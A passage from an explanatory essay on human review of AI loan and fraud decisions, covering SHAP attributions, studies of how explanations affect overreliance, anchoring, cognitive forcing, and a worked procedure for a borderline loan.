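A warning can make a reviewer stop, but she still has to judge whether the software is right. Designers often add an explanation of why the system gave its recommendation, hoping that reviewers will notice bad reasons. Researchers have tested this on members of the public and on professional fraud analysts. In most of the experiments, explanations did little to help people catch errors, and in some they made people worse at it.

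### How feature attribution works

Credit and fraud software often explains a score by feature attribution, which gives each input, such as income, a share of the credit or blame. The best-known method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. It is based on work in game theory by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who asked in 1953 how a group should divide its earnings when some members contribute more than others. He proposed imagining the members joining one at a time, in every possible order, and paying each the average of what she adds when she joins. When SHAP is applied to a credit model, the facts about an applicant replace the members, and the change in her estimated risk replaces the earnings.

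Suppose a model estimates that an applicant has a 10% chance of default. The estimate rises to 20% if the model is given only the fact that she has used most of her credit limit, to 15% if it is given only the fact that she recently changed jobs, and to 35% if it is given both. How much each fact adds depends on which is added first.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 points | 35 − 20 = 15 points |
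| B, then A | 35 − 15 = 20 points | 15 − 10 = 5 points |
| Average | 15 points | 10 points |

A therefore gets 15 points and B gets 10. Together they make up the 25 points between the starting estimate and the final one, and Shapley values always add up in this way. For any number of facts, the share of fact *i* is:

$$
\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]
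$$

Here *N* is the full set of *n* facts, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's estimate given only the facts in *S*. The term in square brackets is the change in the estimate when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. With two facts, both fractions are one half.

A loan file with 40 fields has more than a trillion such groups, so software has to use shortcuts. A version called TreeSHAP does the calculation quickly for models built from decision trees. Because the model needs a value in every field, the software usually treats a fact as unknown by filling its field with values from other applicants and averaging the results.

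### What the bars leave out

A reviewer would typically see the result as two bars, with a longer one for A. Suppose she doubts the document behind fact B and decides to disregard that fact. She might subtract B's 10 points and get a risk of 25%, but the model's estimate with A alone is 20%. If the bank refuses loans above 22%, she would turn down an applicant whom the model would have accepted without B. Together, the two facts raise the risk by 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley method splits those 10 points equally between the facts, and the bars don't show this.

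A bar also can't show whether the value behind it is correct. Like the German banks' red light, it looks the same whether someone earns nothing or the income field is empty. A long bar doesn't show that the model was right to rely so heavily on a fact, either.

The most serious gap is relevant facts that the model ignored. For the German couple living on severance money, the display would show a long bar for the missing income and nothing for the severance payment, because the model had no data on it. If the model had received that data but given it no weight, the bar would have had no length, and a screen that lists only the most important inputs would have left it out.

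People may not look for these gaps, because the bars lead them to add up the numbers instead. In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 20 undergraduates thought aloud as they tried to predict an AI's output from five attributes, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. When the explanation was a set of bars pointing towards one answer or the other, all of them added up the bars, often looking only at the largest. That is a sensible way to predict the AI's output, but a loan reviewer who does the same adds 15 and 10 to 10 and gets 35%, which was already on her screen.

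### The FCA's trial with loan decisions

The largest test of explanations in lending comes from the FCA. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults online and asked each to imagine being the applicant in five loan decisions made by an algorithm, and to accept or challenge each decision. Participants knew the algorithm could make mistakes and earned money for every correct answer.

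The researchers built the algorithm themselves from credit-file data. It was a simple decision tree that predicted whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. Two of the five decisions were correct, one approval and one refusal. The other three were wrong refusals, each with a different cause:

- The algorithm used incorrect data. The explanation listed a debt-collection account, but the applicant's profile showed that there wasn't one.
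- The algorithm relied on one feature. It refused an applicant because of debt-collection accounts alone, although she earned £180,000 a year and was using only 11% of her available credit.
- The algorithm failed to consider relevant features, including the applicant's income of £280,000.

Everyone saw the same profiles and decisions, but the researchers randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of explanation. The control was a plain data list of every input available to the algorithm, including those it had not used, with each input's source and the average for past applicants. The features explanation listed only the inputs the algorithm had considered, with how important each one was and whether it made approval more or less likely. A combined version added the sources and averages to the features explanation. The fullest version also gave the exact decision rule, in the form "if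 X is greater than Y, then accept".

The table gives the share of people who judged each decision correctly with the plain data list and, for the other versions, the difference from that share in percentage points.

| | Plain data list | Features | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong refusal: incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
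| Wrong refusal: reliance on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Wrong refusal: relevant features ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Confident of challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Showing participants the rule instead of a plain list made no reliable difference when the algorithm's decision was correct. The rule helped slightly when the data were wrong, but did much more harm when the algorithm's reasoning was wrong. Only half of the participants who saw the list challenged the refusal of someone who earned £280,000, and nearly seven in ten of those who saw the rule accepted it.

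With the fuller explanations, people understood better what drove the algorithm's decision but were worse at judging whether it was right. Between 83% and 85% could identify the feature that mattered most to the algorithm, depending on the version, compared with 67% with the plain list. They were also more likely to call the information sufficient, especially with the rule (78%, against 62% for the plain list).

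Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first, about the salience of errors, is that people notice a simple mistake more easily when they have less to read. By their count, the plain list contained more data points than the other versions, which could explain why people spotted the false debt-collection account slightly less often with it. The second, about confirmatory information, is that people who see the algorithm's logic may check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether the logic makes sense. Adding the rule to the combined explanation lowered accuracy on the one-feature refusal from 71% to 59%, which fits the second hypothesis well.

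The trial was not designed to test either hypothesis, and the results may have other causes. Only the plain list included the unused facts in the explanation. The other versions still showed the £280,000 income in the profile, but the explanation below drew attention away from it.

These results may not apply to a bank's staff. The participants were lay people judging invented cases, and an experienced credit analyst would surely be more suspicious of a refusal at that income. The algorithm was much simpler than many lenders' models, and "correct" meant agreement with the researchers' own predictions of who would miss a payment. Three of the five decisions were wrong, a far higher share than a reviewer would normally see. All three were refusals, so the trial provides no evidence about wrongly approved loans. Each kind of error appeared in only one case, so some of the difference between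 errors may come from the particular applicants.

### When seeing the model hides the odd case

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) had already reported a result similar to the FCA's. In its experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. The researchers varied only whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether participants saw the weight it gave to each fact or none of its workings.

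People who could see the workings of a model that used only two facts about each apartment were better at predicting its output than people who couldn't, as the researchers had expected. They were no more inclined to follow the model on ordinary apartments, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. The model's prices were far too high for two unusual apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Unexpectedly, people who could see the workings corrected those prices less than people who couldn't.

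Repeating the experiment with prices closer to the American average gave much the same result. In a further experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model's, and those who could see the workings corrected its mistakes better than before. The final experiment tested whether people had overlooked the odd layouts among so many figures. The disadvantage of seeing the workings nearly disappeared among participants who saw a note saying the apartment was unusual.

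That last result supports something like the FCA researchers' idea about salience. It also suggests a simple remedy, which is for software to detect and mark rare combinations of facts. However, the experiments have the same weakness as the FCA's trial. The participants were members of the public, and a professional valuer would probably notice the extra bathrooms without a note.

### Fraud analysts

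Two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts are more relevant to a bank. The analysts reviewed payments to a large online retailer that the fraud model had scored as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. In one, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), they worked first with only the transaction details, then also with the model's score, and finally with an explanation of the score as well. The explanation listed the six most influential features, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The researchers compared SHAP with two other ways of calculating each feature's influence: TreeInterpreter, which follows a case through the model's decision trees, and LIME, which fits a simpler model around the case.

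The analysts were most accurate with the transaction details alone. The score made them faster but much less accurate, and the explanations appeared to recover most of the lost accuracy. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, thought the test was too unlike the analysts' real work, so they designed another. It used the same transactions, but no analyst saw one they had already reviewed.

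In the new test, 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, which was the real share among reviewed payments, compared with half in the earlier test. Analysts could now pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague, as they can in their jobs, and each condition had 500 transactions instead of 200 or 300. The researchers also added two sham explanations. One listed features chosen at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

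The redesigned test also measured the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes would have cost, shown in the last column of the table. The researchers estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, because it loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud, and that blocking a legitimate $100 order costs about $80 in present and future sales.

| What the analysts saw | Jesus and colleagues: accuracy | Time | Amarasinghe and colleagues: accuracy | Time | Revenue lost |
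|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 62% | 60 s | 77% | 79 s | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51% | 45 s | 82% | 51 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 60% | 46 s | 82% | 67 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 s | 81% | 66 s | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 59% | 50 s | 83% | 58 s | 11.6% |
| With random features | – | – | 83% | 56 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81% | 62 s | 9.7% |

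In the redesigned test, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. None of the explanations led to a statistically significant gain in accuracy or drop in lost revenue, and the real ones did no better than the shams. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts reliably slower, by about 15 seconds a payment. The researchers think the explanations gave them more to look at without adding useful information, which cognitive load theory would call extraneous load.

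The accuracy figures in the two tests are not directly comparable, because accuracy depends on how common fraud is. An analyst who catches 40% of frauds and wrongly blocks 10% of honest payments would score 65% if half of the payments were fraudulent and 82.5% if 15% were. With 15% fraud, approving every payment would score 85%, higher than the analysts scored under any condition, but would catch no fraud. The analysts may also have worked differently in the earlier test because they expected far less fraud than the researchers had put into the sample.

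Neither test provides firm evidence that explanations helped. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier improvement from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not. The main conflict is over the score, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in one test and raised it by 6 in the other. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the fraud rate, the analysts' options and the number of cases at once, so their results don't show which change mattered most.

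Most of the time saved with the score came from fewer referrals, so the analysts may not have been reading much faster. The researchers counted each payment referred to a senior colleague as a correct decision that took an extra ten minutes. With the score, analysts referred 2.2% of payments instead of 5.9%, which alone would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved on the average payment.

The analysts felt more confident with genuine explanations, although they performed no better. They were sure of 24% of their decisions when they had only the score, and of 27% to 36% with the genuine explanations. They also rated the sham explanations as poor information, so they could tell good explanations from bad ones, but this made no difference to their results.

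The study had only three analysts, the retailer's whole team, and they always saw the explanations last, so practice and boredom may have affected the comparison. Unlike at work, they received no feedback on their mistakes. In interviews, they asked for explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data. One wanted all the important points in one window, to avoid scrolling.

### When checking costs less

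*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) makes an argument close to the analysts' request. Overreliance means following an AI's recommendation when it is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues regard it as a choice, whereas many researchers treat it as a bias that people can hardly avoid. A person can do the task herself, check the AI's answer, or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks an error. She will check only if what she stands to gain from being right justifies the effort.

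The argument explains why so many experiments found no benefit. If reading an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, people have no more reason to check the answer than before, so they go on accepting it. Explanations should help when the task is hard and they are quick to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was wrong one time in five. For some participants, the explanation was a highlighted path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

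In small and medium-sized mazes, people followed the AI's wrong answers just as often with the highlighted path as without it. In the largest mazes, which took a lot of work to solve by hand, the path reduced overreliance. The researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones too. When they made the explanations harder to use, for example by replacing the path with written directions such as "left, up, right", the benefit shrank. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

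A lender can apply the same reasoning to money. Suppose the software is wrong in one case in 100, a wrong decision costs the bank €2,000 on average, and a check catches half of the errors. Each check then saves the bank €10 on average. If the reviewer's time costs €36 an hour, a 20-minute check costs €12 and isn't worth making, but a one-minute check costs only 60 cents. The reviewer's own calculation may be different, because the bank bears the loss while she makes the effort. This is one reason a bonus for speed could cancel out the benefit of a good explanation.

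Errors in a loan file are rarely as clear as a maze path that goes through a wall. The closest equivalent in the FCA's trial was the false debt-collection account, where the explanation contradicted the applicant's profile. More than 90% of participants caught it, and two of the fuller explanations helped a little. When the algorithm ignored a high income, nothing on the screen was inconsistent, and participants had to decide for themselves how much the income should count. Feature bars make it easier to see what the model did, but they don't make it easier to find out whether the applicant will repay.

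The theory explains less well why the fuller explanations did harm. By its logic, if an explanation doesn't make checking easier, people should do about as well as they would without it. The FCA's participants did worse, which suggests that an explanation can also change what people think they are supposed to check.

### Analyses written by language models

Lenders can now ask a language model to write a paragraph or a whole credit memo in support of a recommendation. A reviewer can read this more easily than a bar chart. But if the memo makes a dozen claims about an applicant, she still has to check each one against its source document, and fluent prose can make her feel that she has already done so.

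A field experiment led by Harvard Business School suggests that a written rationale makes people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendation. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, asked 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, to screen 48 entries in a competition for ideas in global health. Some worked without AI. Others saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, either alone or with a written rationale. On subjective criteria, evaluators who saw the rationale followed the AI 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. On objective criteria, there was no clear difference. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

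This is evidence that the evaluators were persuaded, but not necessarily that they were wrong, because subjective criteria have no agreed right answer. Lenders should still take it seriously, because banks leave subjective questions to people, such as whether an applicant's job is secure or a small firm's plan is realistic. A reviewer who agrees more often because the memo reads well adds less judgement of her own.

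Source documents may matter more than written explanations. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate the energy used to build it. Half of the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants could either use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. Some read an explanation of the verdict, some read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and some saw only the verdict and a percentage. All could open two evidence documents on the same screen.

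Participants relied on 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. The type of explanation did not reliably change either figure. Participants reported basing their decisions on the evidence in 68% of cases and on the AI's explanation in 52%. Nearly everyone opened some of the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier study where AI answers cited their sources as web links, people clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The tasks were different, but having the documents on the same screen probably made participants more likely to open them.

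Only 55% to 57% of people who had a written explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who had none. The explanation seems to have replaced some of the reading. This did no measurable harm in the experiment, but it might do more harm in a bank, where the documents are longer and most recommendations are right. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, so the reviewers who most need the evidence may use it least.

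Warren and colleagues did not include a group without access to the evidence, so their study can't show how many errors the documents prevented. The researchers had also removed the names of the sources, so participants couldn't judge where the documents came from. Some used statistics as a sign of reliability instead. Reviewers with the same habit would be more likely to trust a forged payslip, because it consists mostly of exact figures.

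### Explanations that a reviewer can check

The most direct way to make checking faster is to link each claim to its source. For the applicant whose payslip shows €150 more than her application form, a memo might include the sentence "Her income of €3,150 leaves a margin of €10 below the cap." Clicking on €3,150 should open the payslip beside the text, at the right line, so the reviewer can see within seconds whether the extra €150 is overtime. Without the link, the reviewer would have to search the attachments at 50 seconds a file, and would probably take the sentence on trust instead.

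Language models sometimes link to documents that don't exist or don't support the claim. Ordinary software can check that the document is in the file and contains the figure, and can mark any claim that fails, but it can't easily tell whether "€3,150" is a normal month's pay. A reviewer may also come to treat a link as proof and stop opening it, much as she might stop suspecting errors in fields that a screen hasn't marked.

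The number of links also matters, because checking twelve links at ten seconds each takes a reviewer two minutes. The screen should therefore put the claims that could change the outcome at the top. For this applicant, those are her income, her existing repayments and the new instalment, since her margin is only €10. How long she has held her account can go lower down.

Links can't lead reviewers to a fact that the memo leaves out. The memo for the German couple might correctly state, with a link, that neither has a salary, but not mention the severance agreement. The separate panel for facts the model did not use could reveal this omission if it also listed documents that the memo didn't mention. The FCA's plain data list, which included unused inputs, gives some support to this idea.

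For cases that the model may handle badly, a note such as "few past applicants resemble this one" would work like the note about the unusual apartments. Unlike a feature bar, it would give the reviewer a reason to doubt the score. The bank would have to show it only for cases that really are rare, or it would become another routine warning.

It is harder to decide where to show the exact decision rule. Under the ICO's draft guidance, reviewers should understand a system's logic, and auditors need to see the rule to judge whether it makes sense. But in the FCA's trial, showing the rule next to each decision made people more likely to accept bad decisions. A bank could teach the rule in training, with examples of where it fails, and leave it off the screen for individual cases. Nobody has tested whether this would preserve reviewers' judgement, and they would need a way to look up the rule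 when a customer asks.

A bank should test its preferred version on several kinds of wrong recommendation before adopting it. A lender that had run the FCA's trial with only the data-entry error would have chosen the features explanation or the combined one. If it had asked people which version gave them enough information, it would have chosen the one with the rule, which led to the worst decisions of the four.

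## Should reviewers form a view before they see the AI's?

In the FCA's trial, people saw the algorithm's decision before they judged it, and the fuller explanations made them worse at noticing faulty reasoning. A bank could instead have the reviewer read the file and form a view before the software shows her its recommendation. The London trader noticed the mistaken order on the one screen where they expected a particular figure. Similarly, a reviewer might work out that an applicant can afford the loan if the extra €150 is regular pay. A recommendation to refuse would then go against her expectation and give her a reason to look again.

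### The pull of a number already seen

People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and estimated the actual percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

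A credit score carries information, so a reviewer is often right to move towards it, but anchoring does harm when the score is wrong. Suppose a reviewer would put the chance of default at 10% after reading a file on its own, but the screen shows her the model's 30% first. She may look for reasons to adjust the 30%, find a few, and stop at 25%. She could do this even after checking every document, so telling her to be more thorough wouldn't help much.

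Designers can arrange the work in several ways:

- **AI first.** The recommendation appears with the file, as the German traffic light does.
- **Person first.** The reviewer records a decision or estimate, then sees the AI's and can change hers.
- **AI on request.** The reviewer sees the recommendation only if she clicks for it.
- **AI after a delay.** The file appears at once and the recommendation some seconds later.
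- **Evidence only.** The software sets out what counts for and against each option and recommends nothing.

Requiring reviewers to give their own answer, click or wait before they see the AI's view is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they take the easy answer. The idea comes partly from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors pause before they settle on the first diagnosis that fits.

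### Estimating the risk of a loan

Ben Green, who later wrote the critique of oversight policies, and the computer scientist Yiling Chen tested several of these arrangements on loans in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). They recruited 732 people online and asked them to estimate how likely each of 40 borrowers was to default. The loans were real loans from the American company Lending Club, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. Participants saw seven facts about each loan, including the borrower's income and the interest rate, and answered in steps of 10%.

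The researchers scored each estimate as 1 minus the square of its distance from the outcome, counting repayment as 0 and default as 1. Someone who estimates a 20% chance of default scores 0.96 if the borrower repays (1 − 0.2²) and 0.36 if the borrower defaults (1 − 0.8²). Participants earned more for higher scores.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| The loan only | 0.757 |
| The model's estimate, and the outcome after each answer | 0.779 |
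| The model's estimate with the loan | 0.802 |
| The loan, then the model's estimate after a first answer | 0.813 |
| The model's estimates alone, with no person | 0.823 |

People did best when they gave their own answer before seeing the model's estimate. The advantage over seeing the estimate immediately was statistically reliable but small. Filling in the estimate as the answer in advance, or adding an explanation, made no reliable difference compared with simply showing the estimate.

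The scores are less impressive than they look, because about 26% of the borrowers in the sample defaulted and a participant who answered 30% every time would have scored about 0.806. That is higher than the average for people who saw the model's estimate with the loan. People who answered first scored slightly above that, but still below the model. They also didn't learn when to trust the model. After answering first, people who were more confident in their own estimates were, if anything, less accurate. People whose model had performed better on their 40 loans rated it as less accurate.

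The low score for people who learned each outcome is a warning for banks that want to show reviewers what happened to their loans. After the first outcome, many participants began answering 0% or 100%, apparently because each borrower had either repaid or not. But one default doesn't prove that an estimate of 10% risk was wrong. Reviewers would probably learn more from a summary of many loans, such as how many of the applicants they thought safe had repaid.

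In a parallel task, 1,156 people estimated whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be rearrested. Participants tended to give higher estimates than the model for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. The average gap was 2.3 percentage points when they saw the model's estimate immediately and 0.6 points when they made their own estimate first. The loan data did not include race, so the researchers could not check whether the same happens in lending.

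### When a score changes what matters

A lender must estimate risk and decide how much of it to accept. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether seeing a model's risk estimate changes the second judgement. In one part of the experiment, 1,100 members of the public considered applications for government home-improvement loans, which are meant for people on low incomes who can't borrow affordably from a bank. Only some participants saw the model's estimate. Within each group, about three-quarters approved or rejected 30 applications, and the rest only estimated the risk for 40.

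The researchers had different people estimate risk and make the decisions, because asking someone to estimate risk might make her think more about it when she decides. They used the average risk estimate for each applicant as a stand-in for what the deciders believed.

Seeing the model's estimates lowered people's average estimate of the risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made their estimates more accurate. In Green and Chen's simulations, this change alone would have cut the rejection rate to 14.9%. But the actual rate stayed about the same, at 22.1% without the model and 23.1% with it. People who thought an applicant had a 30% risk had an 8.7% chance of rejecting them if they hadn't seen the model's estimate, and an 18.8% chance if they had.

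Participants didn't seem to notice the shift. Those who saw the model's estimates gave risk more weight, even as they expressed less support for basing decisions on it. The researchers favour the explanation that showing a risk figure on screen draws attention to risk at the expense of the loan's other purposes.

The effect may be smaller at a commercial lender, which has less reason than a government to accept risky borrowers and whose credit staff routinely think about default. The experiment also didn't vary whether reviewers decided before or after seeing the model's figure, so it doesn't show whether deciding first would have protected the applicants. It does suggest that a bank should be careful about what it asks reviewers for first, because asking for a percentage might turn their attention to risk just as the model's figure does.

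### Making people think

In the best-known test of cognitive forcing, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals online. For each meal, they were asked to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

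Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs. They either answered first and could then revise, clicked a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
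| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but participants still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. The three designs did not differ reliably, so the study gives a bank no reason to prefer asking reviewers for a first answer over adding a delay.

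Forcing also made almost no difference to accuracy across all meals. If people got 19 points better when the AI was wrong, they must therefore have got roughly 5 points worse when it was right. This is underreliance, the opposite error, in which people reject good advice. On those figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. With a model that is wrong in one case in 20, forcing would add about 1 point to overall accuracy and take away nearly 5. The calculation is rough, and results for meals may not hold for loans, but it is a strong argument against forcing reviewers to think hard about every file, unless missing the model's errors does far more harm than rejecting its good advice.

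Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as more complex. Average ratings for trust and preference were also slightly lower, but not reliably. A clearer pattern appeared across individual ratings, where people did best on the AI's mistakes with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. The researchers measured participants' "need for cognition", meaning how much a person enjoys demanding thought, and compared the upper and lower halves. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% in the upper half. The rise in the lower half, from 3% to about 6%, could have been due to chance. Both halves improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient alone. The upper half liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones.

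The loan and meal studies reached different results on overall accuracy, perhaps because they asked for different kinds of answer. Someone who estimates a risk at 10% and sees a model's estimate of 30% can settle on 20%, but a person choosing between rice and beans has to pick one. A loan reviewer's final decision is also a choice between two options, approve or refuse.

### What people do with their first answer

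In two later studies, everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer, so neither compares that order with showing the AI's answer immediately. They are still useful for seeing what happened after people gave their first answer.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions each about meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw it again with one of six additions: a written explanation, a visual one, the AI's confidence, a request to enter their own confidence and guess the AI's, questions from the AI to prompt reflection, or a chart comparing their past performance with the AI's.

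In 203 cases, a participant had the right answer before the AI suggested a wrong one, and in 94 of those cases (46%) they gave up the right answer. In another 481 cases, the participant was wrong and the AI was right, and they switched to the right answer in 200 of them (42%). Answering first therefore didn't reliably protect people from the AI's mistakes, but it still let many of them benefit from its correct suggestions.

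The comparison of the six additions is harder to draw conclusions from. With only 18 people per design, the study could easily have missed real differences, and its abstract and results section differ on which designs improved accuracy. Both report an improvement from showing the AI's confidence level, and neither reports one from asking people to enter their own confidence or from the reflective questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that these last two designs demanded too much effort. Participants rated both as less useful and less comfortable than a written explanation.

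In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing piece of a pattern, and told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their answer after seeing each.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
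|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made students more accurate but no more confident, while the explanation raised only their confidence. The last thing a bank reviewer reads before she decides might likewise make her more confident without making her more accurate. But Cohen and colleagues found that explanations improved accuracy in a separate study, in which 80 students answered verbal reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test and saw everything in one stage. Those who saw only the AI's answer scored 48.5%, and those who also saw a language model's explanation scored 72.5%, better than the AI's own 60%. A loan memo is closer to a verbal argument than to a pattern of shapes, so the puzzle result alone is a poor reason to leave explanations out. However, the law-school questions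 contained everything needed to check the argument, which a loan file may not.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes removing the AI's recommendation altogether. In his alternative, "evaluative AI", the person considers possible answers and the software supplies evidence for and against each one.

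One way to measure such evidence is to compare how common a fact is under each answer. Suppose 30% of borrowers who later defaulted had missed a payment in the past year, compared with 10% of those who repaid. A missed payment is then three times as common among defaulters, so it counts against the applicant. The logarithm of that ratio is called the weight of evidence. It is positive for facts that point to default and negative for those that point to repayment, and the weights of unrelated facts can be added.

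Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a design based on this measure. People made more accurate decisions with it than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone. They also relied less on the AI and were slightly more likely to reject its advice when it was right.

A loan reviewer using such a screen would see that the missed payment counts against the applicant and four years in the same job count in the applicant's favour, and would have to weigh them herself. The screen removes the single number that might anchor the reviewer, although a long column of evidence on one side works almost like a recommendation. Weighing the evidence also takes longer than accepting an answer, and Miller concedes that recommendations may be better for decisions at scale. Like the feature bars, the screen would show nothing about the German couple's severance payment.

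### Objections to deciding first

The most obvious drawback is the extra time, and the experiments provide little data on it. Buçinca and colleagues reported an average of 15 minutes for their whole study but did not report times for each design. A 30-second wait on each of 500 files would use 250 minutes of a 420-minute day. Asking for a first answer adds less time if the reviewer was going to read the file anyway, because she only has to record her view. If she wasn't going to read it, the extra time is what a real review requires.

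In some jobs, reviewers can't form a view before they see the AI's. A fraud analyst knows from the alert that the software has flagged a case before she opens it, so the bank can hide the score but not the flag. A trader with seconds to confirm an order can't stop to estimate its total, but could enter the intended total before the software prepares the order. Similarly, a manager could enter what she expects to pay a supplier before an AI agent starts work on the invoice.

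People may also defend their first answer. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle study, students who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, but 36% of the time when they were most confident. Relying on confidence this way is sensible if confident people are usually right, but Green and Chen found no sign that they are. People who estimated loan risks did revise their answers, which raised their average score from 0.799 to 0.813. A bank might make reviewers more willing to revise by calling the first view provisional and keeping it out of performance reviews, though none of these studies tested that.

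Forcing might add to the load on reviewers who already have too much to do. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, notes that excessive disruption can increase cognitive load and reduce performance or trust. The food experiment is mildly reassuring, since participants found the task no more difficult with forcing than without it. But they looked at 26 meals in 15 minutes, and a loan reviewer might find forcing harder on her fortieth file, late in the afternoon.

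Finally, staff may enter a token first answer, such as "approve" every time, and wait for the recommendation. Participants in the loan experiment didn't do this. Their first answers scored 0.799, against 0.757 for people who never saw the model, apparently because they had learned from its estimates on earlier loans. But they did only 40 loans and knew they would earn more for accuracy. A reviewer with a daily quota has a reason to type anything that opens the next screen, and Bainbridge's warning that operators can write down numbers without noticing them applies here. The screen could ask her to click on the fact that decides the case, which is harder, though not impossible, to do without reading.

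### A procedure for a borderline loan

These results favour asking reviewers for a first view on a few files where it could change the outcome. Buçinca and colleagues similarly propose using the strictest designs only in the small fraction of cases where those designs are forecast to help.

Take the applicant whose form gives an income of €3,000 and whose payslip shows €3,150. Suppose the bank refuses loans when the model puts the risk of default above 22%, and the model gives 24% with the lower income and 21% with the higher one. The procedure could run as follows:

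1. Before anyone opens the file, the software runs the model with both incomes. The recommendation changes from refuse to approve, so the software asks for a first view. It does the same when an important field is empty, as the German couple's income was. If the risk were 6% with either income, it would show the recommendation immediately.
2. The reviewer sees the comparison table, the documents and anything the customer has said, but no score or colour. The queue must not give the answer away either, for example by grouping these files under "likely refusals".
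3. She chooses "approve", "refuse" or "can't tell yet", and clicks on the fact that matters most. The screen doesn't ask for a percentage. In this case she clicks on the payslip, chooses "can't tell yet" and phones the customer, who explains that the €150 is a permanent pay rise and sends her employer's letter. The reviewer changes her view to "approve".
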